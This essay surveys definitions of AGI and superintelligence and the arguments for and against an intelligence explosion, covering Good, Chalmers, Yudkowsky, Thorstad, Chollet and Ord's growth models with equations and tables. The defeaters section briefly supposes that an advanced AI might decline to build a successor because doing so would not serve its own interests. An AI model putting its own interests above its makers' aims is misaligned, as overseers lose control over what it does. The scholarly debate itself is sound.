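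The list is an odd measure of ordinary human ability. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, it includes laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Most adults can laugh at the right moments, but hardly any can write such a screenplay. The consultancy Forrester complained that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and that Marcus had switched to them from a definition he helped to develop. Marcus did co-write *A Definition of AGI*, which came out eleven months before Astra and has no score for it.

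Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reaches the opposite verdict using its own definition, which requires a system to learn new skills, collaborate and build software tools. Forrester thinks Astra only just passes on two of the three and is weakest at collaboration, but still declares that AGI is here. It concedes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues would count this against a system, under the ability on which they scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero.

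The loosest standard comes from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed to him that an AI would count as AGI if it could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). On 6 September he said that AGI had arrived with Astra, this time without defining it. Marcus objected that such a claim muddies the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

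Much of this dispute is about which of Astra's abilities should count toward AGI, but part of it is factual. Marcus wants to know how well Astra's skill at working out the rules of a game carries over to messier problems, and further testing could answer that under any definition of AGI.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, agrees that AGI has not arrived but would look for evidence of it in the economy. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen three or four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He forecasts a boom over the next five years that is twice as fast and twice as strong as the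 dot-com boom. Interest rates are better evidence of AI's expected consequences than of its ability, because a system could match an educated adult on every test and still cost too much for most companies to use.

### Superintelligence and Good's machine

The best-known definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's ultraintelligent machine is nearly the same idea but stricter, because it must far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. A machine that outdid everyone at science, engineering and strategy but wrote poor poetry could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

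This small difference affects Good's argument, which depends on the machine being better than people at designing machines. His definition guarantees that. Bostrom's allows exceptions, and machine design could be one of them, though that would be odd for a mind that excelled at almost everything else.

Neither definition includes how the machine came to exist or how quickly. Good's machine exists first and then sets off the explosion. In Yudkowsky's bolder claim, the explosion produces superintelligence. Someone who says that superintelligence will come "with" the intelligence explosion may therefore mean that it will cause the explosion or result from it.

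The United States government now uses "super intelligence" much more broadly. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a separate definition.

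### How level and process come apart

If Brockman is right about Astra, AGI without an intelligence explosion has already happened, because Chan and colleagues knew of GPT-6 and did not think that an explosion had begun. This situation could last. A system that matches a well-educated adult may be unable to do AI research, since most well-educated adults can't do it either. A more capable system might need too much computing power to run many copies. Suppose that a laboratory with 1,000 researchers builds a system as good as they are, but has only enough chips to run 100 copies. Its research workforce then grows by a tenth, which is useful but not enough to count as an explosion.

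Ord also allows that self-improvement might only multiply the speed of progress by a fixed amount. If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed there, progress would speed up once and then continue steadily. Governments or companies could also deliberately prevent an explosion. Ord mentions rules such as monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels.

An explosion could also begin without AGI. A text-only system would lose at least 20 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues because it could not see or hear, so it could never be an AGI by their definition. But it could still read papers, write training code, plan experiments and interpret the results. If it did all this better than the best people and at a low enough cost, progress might accelerate. Much narrower systems have already helped. Ord cites one from 2022 that found a more efficient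 way to multiply matrices, an operation that accounts for most of the calculation in a neural network.

A sceptic could reply that real research takes judgement, long-range planning and memory, so any system that could do all of it would be general for most purposes. This is reasonable, but its strength depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to learn any human skill, a system could be an excellent AI researcher and still be far from AGI. There is almost no gap between the two if AGI means the ability to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, because people do almost all software research on computers.

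The distinction between a level of ability and a process of growth is clearest in several recent mathematical models. These assume that AI can already do research as well as a person, and track only how much compute it needs to do so. Ord calls the resulting growth an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers a company can run rises faster and faster, but each one stays as clever as before. He regards this as a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent.

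Such an explosion could easily stall below superintelligence. Suppose that the laboratory in the earlier example doubles efficiency ten times, each time faster than the last, and then finds no further improvements. It can now run about 100,000 copies instead of 100, but each is still only as good as a human researcher, so none is an ultraintelligent machine. In his book, however, Bostrom also counted a large group of ordinary minds as a superintelligence if its overall performance vastly exceeded that of anything existing today. By that definition, 100,000 tireless researchers who shared everything they learned might qualify as a group.

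Ord thinks something would probably end any explosive growth, just as a growing population eventually runs short of food. Early growth can fit an explosive model very well without showing how high the limit is. If the limit on intelligence were only a little above the level of the best human researchers, an intelligence explosion would not lead to superintelligence.

People could also reach superintelligence slowly. Machines passed the best human players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, after separate research efforts. If human researchers had to tackle every other field this way, one at a time and with its own data and methods, they might need a century. They could then combine the results into a system that surpassed the best people in almost every field, without AI ever having sped up the research. This path now looks unlikely, because recent models improve in many fields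 at once. But progress could still be slow if each improvement were harder to find than the one before.

Good would probably answer that the explosion would start once the superintelligence was finished. It might, but that is a further prediction about a machine that would already exist. If AI did the slow research itself, the process would still be an intelligence explosion by the LessWrong Wiki's definition, with a soft takeoff. This case is therefore a clear example of superintelligence without an intelligence explosion only if people do the research.

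### What a forecast date refers to

A date for AGI means little unless the definition is given. In August 2025 Forrester predicted that the first of its four stages of AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and it now considers that prediction fulfilled. Someone who prefers ARC Prize's definition could agree with every factual claim Forrester makes about Astra and still not expect AGI until 2035.

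To turn a date for AGI into a date for an explosion, a forecaster must also estimate how likely an explosion is once AGI exists and how long it would take to begin. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and that, if it does, there is a 30% chance of an explosion starting within a year. Those estimates imply an 18% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2035 and an explosion follows within a year, and so by the end of 2036. She must then add the chance of an explosion that begins without AGI. In that case, anyone who treats AGI as a warning sign would get the warning too late or not at all.

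The gap between someone's predicted dates for AGI and superintelligence implies a forecast of how fast AI will improve between the two. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031 is predicting extremely fast progress, and needs to explain what would drive it. If they expect superintelligence in 2060 instead, they don't have to assume an intelligence explosion.

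## The argument that machine designers would produce an explosion

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion is only two sentences long. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion.

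The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third, because a machine could design better machines than people can and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed this gap for machines designed by people. Such a machine cannot be better than the best machine people can design. It can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself.

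This establishes only one improvement, but an explosion needs many. Good gave no reason to think that later machines would keep improving on their designers by as much. Each might improve on the last by less, until progress almost stopped. His argument also leaves open how long a machine would take to design its successor.

### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to show exactly where it failed. He distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as he or she is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

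- *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
- *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion would hold even if AI+ took thirty years to produce AI++, so it allows a much slower rise than the explosion that Chan and colleagues describe.

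Chalmers gave two main reasons to accept equivalence, the premise that there will be human-level AI. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Both reasons support the possibility of human-level AI much better than they support any date for it. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised if it arrived within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

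Extension depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method *extendible* if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because making an accurate copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent. He thought machine learning was probably extendible, because researchers could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

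Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that being good at a task is different from being able to improve how one learns it. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to get better at learning in general. He added that learning algorithms often reach a limit, and that deep learning had not improved itself, since people had made every advance in its algorithms.

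The ceiling has turned out to be less of a problem than Walsh suggested, because larger networks and more training have kept producing more capable models in the ten years since. AI also now does much of the programming. But his distinction still matters, because writing code is only part of research, and a model could become much better at it without becoming better at finding new ways to learn.

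Amplification is the premise that would produce the explosion. Chalmers took the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator as a standard step, and argued that each system would build a successor at least one such step more intelligent than itself. Enough steps lead to AI++. He based this on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system, over perhaps a hundred generations.

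Chalmers considered this thesis the most promising target for an opponent. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it.

A more basic difficulty is that whether intelligence grows explosively depends on the scale used to measure it. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 rise tenfold each time, but their logarithms rise steadily from 1 to 2 to 3. Chalmers therefore allowed only scales that roughly match people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also showed how to state the argument without the word "intelligence". If better programmers can build systems that are better still at programming, then programming ability could explode, along with any abilities that increase with it, such as some kinds of reasoning. He found it more plausible that the ability to do science would grow this way than the ability to be happy.

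### Gains that last and gains that fade

Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 100 on some acceptable scale designs a successor, which designs another, and so on. In the first case, each generation is 10% better than the last. In the second, the gain starts at 10% and halves each generation, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers used these figures to illustrate diminishing returns. In the third, the gain shrinks more slowly, because it is 10% divided by the generation's number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

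| Generation | Constant gains | Halving gains | Slowly fading gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 121.4 | 166.7 |
| Limit | None | About 121.4 | None |

With constant gains, the machines pass 100 times their starting level in generation 49. With halving gains, they never get more than about 21% above it, although every machine is better than the one that designed it. With slowly fading gains, their intelligence rises without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double, so a rise without limit is not enough for an explosion.

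Walsh considered a system in which each gain in intelligence, measured in points, is half the one before. The total gain is then always twice the first. If the system starts at 100 points, a first gain of 10 leads to 20 in all, but a first gain of 200 leads to 400, which would leave it five times as intelligent as it began. Walsh wrote that such a system can never do more than double its intelligence, but that is true only if the first improvement is no more than 50%.

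None of these cases includes a date. At one generation every ten years, 49 generations take nearly five centuries, but at one a month they take about four years. Chalmers described an extreme case in which each machine is twice as fast as its designer as well as 10% more intelligent. If the first design takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

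for an infinite number of generations. Physics rules out the infinity, as he pointed out, but even a few rounds would speed up the process greatly. He also noted that speed could partly make up for diminishing returns. A machine only 21% more intelligent than its ancestor but a thousand times faster would still be a formidable researcher.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious of the *structural* obstacles, the ones that would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might also be close to an upper limit already, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one. People might also be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or machines might keep improving at programming without becoming much better at anything else people care about, which he called a *correlation*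 obstacle.

Defeaters leave the ability intact but stop anyone from using it. War, a technological accident, or a shortage of energy or money could do this, and so could a lack of will. People might not want to build AI+, governments might ban it, or an AI+ might decline to build a successor because its makers designed it that way or because a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers thought such motives were the most likely reason for the sequence to stop. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

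If governments banned the research and enforced the ban for a century, no superintelligence would appear, but his argument could still be sound, because it concerns what intelligent systems would be able to do. A forecast also has to account for what people will allow.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated Chalmers's thesis as a question of how much an AI's abilities would increase each time it used them to improve itself. An AI can use its abilities to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then use its increased abilities to do so again.

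He put numbers on his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, using the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron in it led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. With this number, *k*, just above 1, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut the reactor down. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. The return on each round and the delay between rounds therefore both matter. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but used it to describe three possible outcomes:

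- In an *intelligence fizzle*, *k* is below 1. The return might rise only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work would get back about 6.908. If it added these to the original 1,000 and tried again, it would get 6.915, and further rounds would change almost nothing.
- In an *intelligence combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
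- In an *intelligence explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short. An AI rewrites its software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the third. He argued that evolution had not taken ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to find. He also argued that people had invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent.

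Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also weak evidence for what engineers will find, because natural selection changes genes by trial and error over many generations, while AI researchers change neural networks deliberately. One could meet diminishing returns where the other did not. The paper's more lasting contribution was to ask each side to write down how it expected returns to change, so that historical evidence could rule out some answers. He did not think that anyone in 2013 understood intelligence well enough to calculate the outcome as Fermi had.

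### Whether the gains would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made the most detailed attack on the growth assumptions. He was willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he denied that anyone had given good reason to expect machine intelligence to grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind.

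Thorstad first challenged the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is a single observation from the start of a field, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. He also objected that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Finally, it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These replies are convincing, and although they do not show that the proportionality thesis is false, they leave it with very little support.

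Thorstad made a similar criticism of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which uses the formula

rate of change in intelligence = design effort / difficulty

If an AI's design effort is proportional to its intelligence and the difficulty of improving it stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get faster-than-exponential growth, Bostrom supposed that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. He justified this partly by Moore's law, assuming that people had kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip with roughly constant effort. Thorstad cited economists who found that the effort behind each doubling had risen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that difficulty rises instead.

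Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars that companies spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

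Progress also depends on the number of researchers. Chips kept improving exponentially, even as each researcher became less productive, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Human effort cannot grow like that forever, but in an intelligence explosion the discoveries would supply more and better researchers. Thorstad's examples give reason to doubt that each gain would be as large as the last. Only measurements of AI research can settle whether the workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

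Thorstad next argued that large increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cited a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. That result comes partly from the rating scale. In chess, an extra 400 points usually multiplies a player's odds by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Still, he is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what would rise a thousandfold and why it would matter.

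Bottlenecks would limit growth even if most of the research became very fast. If machines could do nine-tenths of a job instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole job would be only ten times faster. In an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, the deep-learning researcher who created the Keras library accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but thinks that improving one part of a system typically makes another part the bottleneck.

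Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, had earlier tried to model the decline in discoveries. He gave an imaginary field 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrived one at a time, all with the same amount of effort available, and each made the most valuable set of remaining discoveries possible with that effort. On average, the first researcher scored 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

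Chollet then imagined an AI that does AI research and gets faster with each discovery, while the impact of each discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor. The total impact approaches a ceiling, as it does when gains halve each time, so the AI soon stops getting faster and its progress falls towards zero. His simulation only partly supports the assumption of a constant factor, because the scores fall by 61% and then by 21%. If gains shrink slowly enough, their total need not approach a ceiling. A finite stock of discoveries must eventually run out, but Chollet allowed that progress could be exponential at first if the stock were large, and that might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

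The same reply applies to two of Walsh's arguments, that intelligence may have limits and that some problems are beyond any computer, however fast. These are good reasons to reject endless growth, but they rule out an explosion only if the limits lie near the human level, and Walsh did not think they necessarily did. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, even without runaway growth. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) called his case "far from conclusive". In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

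### One machine or a society of them

Other objections apply mainly to the popular image of a lone machine that rewrites its own code until it is superintelligent. The best known of these objections is Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began with a broader claim, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. If this ruled out general ability, it would defeat the argument for an explosion in any form. But Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and thought it useless for understanding the limits of AI. The theorem's average is mostly over problems with no pattern to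 learn, while the real world is full of patterns.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a 151/227 chance, or about two-thirds. The rule adapts to any bias and loses very little if the coin is fair. This makes it more general than a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance. In the same way, he argued, one mind can be more general than another without being good at every conceivable problem.

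Chollet mainly argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, with a small vocabulary and no writing, had little chance to use those gifts. Since it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI, he concluded that no AI would build a better one by itself, any more than a single person could. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology.

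This is a good objection to a machine that improves in isolation, but a much weaker one to the feedback itself, because AI systems can draw on the same culture. They learn from what people have written, use computers, and can work in large numbers. Yudkowsky went further in the MIRI reply and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play huge numbers of games and learn from every one, while AI researchers rarely get such quick and certain answers.

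Chollet's claim that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI does threaten the conclusion. If he is right, better minds would hardly speed up the research, however many there were. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers who thought a thousand times faster, but still had to wait for ordinary computers to run their experiments, might make progress 50 times faster. He thought that giving ordinary researchers computers that were a thousand times faster would speed up progress by at most a factor of five. He gave no evidence for either number, and much of the disagreement depends on them.

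Walsh also criticized claims that the argument does not need. He wrote that faster hardware alone does not make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This counts against relying on speed alone, but Chalmers kept speed and intelligence separate. Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a special tipping point. It may not be one in general, but people currently do most AI research, so a machine that could do their job would matter for that reason alone.

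In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a Google research team, share Chollet's emphasis on culture but, unlike him, expect an explosion. They call the vision of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that intelligence rose when primates lived in larger groups, when people acquired language, and when they developed writing and bureaucracy. None of these steps required better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding how the whole economy worked, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next rise to come from billions of people and even more AI agents, which copy themselves, divide up tasks and combine the results.

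Evans and colleagues' evidence from current AI concerns two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, these models produce something like a debate, questioning and correcting their reasoning from different viewpoints. Evans and colleagues report that this pattern explains the models' greater accuracy, a claim they tested by strengthening the pattern. The result supports their view that good reasoning resembles a conversation. But each debate takes place inside one model, so it is poor evidence that the most capable future system will be a society of many models.

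Even if it is, the argument for an explosion still holds. The machines in Chalmers's argument build successors and don't have to rewrite themselves, and a group can build a successor as well as an individual can. Yudkowsky explicitly included well-coordinated groups among the "agencies" whose returns he wanted to measure. If a million agents together produced better AI, and each improvement brought the next one sooner, the feedback would be the same.

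The paper also uses "intelligence explosion" in an unusually broad sense, which covers changes as gradual as the spread of language and writing. It describes the explosion in this sense as "already here". Chan and colleagues judge that no explosion has begun, but they use a much narrower definition, so the two claims are compatible.

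## How fast growth must be to count as an explosion

Two papers from September 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They acknowledge in a note that making this a precise test is tricky, and they leave that to future work. Their wording covers both three years of advances in eleven months and thirty years in a week. They also don't specify how long the faster pace would have to last.

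Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for growth that speeds up without necessarily becoming infinite. It occurs when AI can make AI progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. This is almost exactly what Tadepalli calls an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion in their sense, but it is not sufficient, because the acceleration can be slow. For example, if the annual growth rate rose from 50% to 60% over a decade, years of progress would not happen in a few months.

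Earlier, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a scenario in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, but they gave no number for the speed.

Defining an explosion as infinite progress in a finite time sets a clear boundary, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI will cross it. Chan and colleagues call such progress impossible, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can only run so fast. Some specific measures can become infinite, such as the average time between a machine's errors if it stops making them. For capability in general, though, the strict definition describes the behavior of a mathematical model, and it is more useful to ask how much of the real process such a model would fit. Ord points out that a model could be accurate for only a short time and still cover an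 enormous range of ability, if AI improved by many orders of magnitude before the model failed.

### The growth exponent

Most of these models start from an equation in which the rate of progress depends on the level that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A measures the ability or efficiency of AI, k is a constant, and p is the *growth exponent*. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is 1, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. For example, A grows linearly when p is 0 and roughly as the square of time when p is one-half. If p is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate. In the standard model of automated research, p is above 1 when the returns to research effort are above 1.

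Suppose that p is 2, k is 1, A starts at 1, and time is in years. Then A = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months, and the third about six weeks. Infinitely many doublings fit into the first year, so A becomes infinite at the end of that year. Ord calls any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date *singular growth*.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that, with the same starting values, A becomes infinite after 1/(p − 1) years if p is above 1, and never does if p is 1 or less. It takes one year when p is 2, ten years when p is 1.1 and a hundred years when p is 1.01.

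In this family of equations, all faster-than-exponential growth is singular. If p never changed, self-sustaining acceleration would always lead to an explosion, even by Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition, but they think p probably would change. They work with a more general quantity, the *elasticity*, which is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when A rises by 1%. The elasticity equals p in the equation above, but in practice it can be above 1 for a while and then fall below 1, producing what they call a "growth spurt".

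Suppose training a model has two steps, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step a thousand times more efficient would cut the total by almost half, but further work on it would save almost nothing. Progress could accelerate and then stall without coming near infinity.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord asked whether the link between accelerating growth and infinity depends on the particular equation. He replaced kA^p with an arbitrary function, f(A), which gives the rate of progress at each level of A. To climb by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

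t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite at that time. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. The rate f(A) must also stay above zero as A rises, or growth would stop.

For f(A) = A², the time to grow from 1 to any level A is 1 − 1/A years, which is always less than one year. For f(A) = A, the time is ln A years, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

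If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises above any fixed number as A grows, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A remains finite after any number of years, because the time to reach a given level grows as log(log A), which increases extremely slowly but without limit. Starting from about 2.7, A reaches a one followed by a hundred zeros in 5.4 years. The solution to this equation is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil preferred to models that reach infinity.

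In Ord's example of how such growth could arise, there are A AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He admits that this is a narrow target, since growth would fall short if new ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

A small change in the growth equation can also determine whether A becomes infinite in finite time. Moravec set A's growth rate to A(1 + log A), which lets growth start from A = 1, and found that A stays finite at all times. When he squared the part in brackets, A became infinite after one unit of time.

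The table compares Moravec's version with several values of p. In every row k is 1 and A starts at 1.

| Rate of progress | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Years to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 999 | 999,999 | Never |
| p = 0.5 | 61.2 | 1,998 | Never |
| p = 1 | 6.91 | 13.8 | Never |
| A(1 + log A) | 2.07 | 2.70 | Never |
| p = 1.1 | 4.99 | 7.49 | 10 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |

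Growth with a p of 1.1 is singular, but it takes nearly three times as long to reach a million as growth at A(1 + log A), which is not singular. The singular growth catches up only in the last instant before year 10, when both quantities have more than 9,500 digits. Any real process would have reached some limit long before then.

Singular growth can also look modest until just before it becomes infinite. If a measure of progress, A, starts at 0 and grows at a rate of e^A per year, it becomes infinite after one year. About 24 minutes before that, it has only reached 10.

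Ord uses a simpler example to warn against inferring from a short run of data that growth will become infinite. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, people might think it was heading towards infinity. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. It would still increase by a factor of about three trillion in two years, so growth can be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite.

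### Generation time

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain in ability speeds up research immediately. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because researchers or AI systems must design, build and deploy a change before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*, a term he borrowed from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions.

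He compares the process to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that people rarely notice them, and a continuous equation describes them well enough. Rounds of AI improvement can be much longer. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, a better method for the main training run takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

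The delay makes a large difference to the earlier case in which the rate of progress is A². Starting from 1, A becomes infinite after one year if every gain counts immediately. Suppose instead that each round takes a fixed year and adds A² at the end:

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The next number is more than ten trillion. This growth is explosive by any ordinary standard, but A is finite in every year, because only finitely many rounds have happened before any given date and each has added a finite amount. The same is true for any rule, however steep, even if the rounds get shorter, as long as each lasts at least some fixed minimum time, which could be as short as one second.

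Doubling time, the more familiar measure, does not reveal this limit. In the fifth year of the example, A doubles every 34 days on average, and in the sixth it doubles every 17 days. The doubling time is approaching zero, so growth is faster than exponential, but the generation time is still exactly a year.

Ord's main result is a theorem about growth in rounds. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

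- The rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- With enough rounds, A passes every finite level.

Greatly exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. The first condition is hard to meet. If successive rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years, but their total time grows without limit, so infinitely many would never fit into a finite period. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, infinitely many fit into about 101 years. The second condition is easy to meet, since even gains that shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓, and so on, eventually add up to more than any given level.

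Ord combines these into two cases that show how strange the boundary is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits after little more than two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Starting from 1, A reaches only about 70 in the first fifty years, but it becomes infinite about fifty years later.

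Read strictly, Cunningham and colleagues' definition counts the second case as an intelligence explosion but not the first, a result few people would want. Chan and colleagues' definition classifies the first case sensibly and counts the second as ordinary progress for decades.

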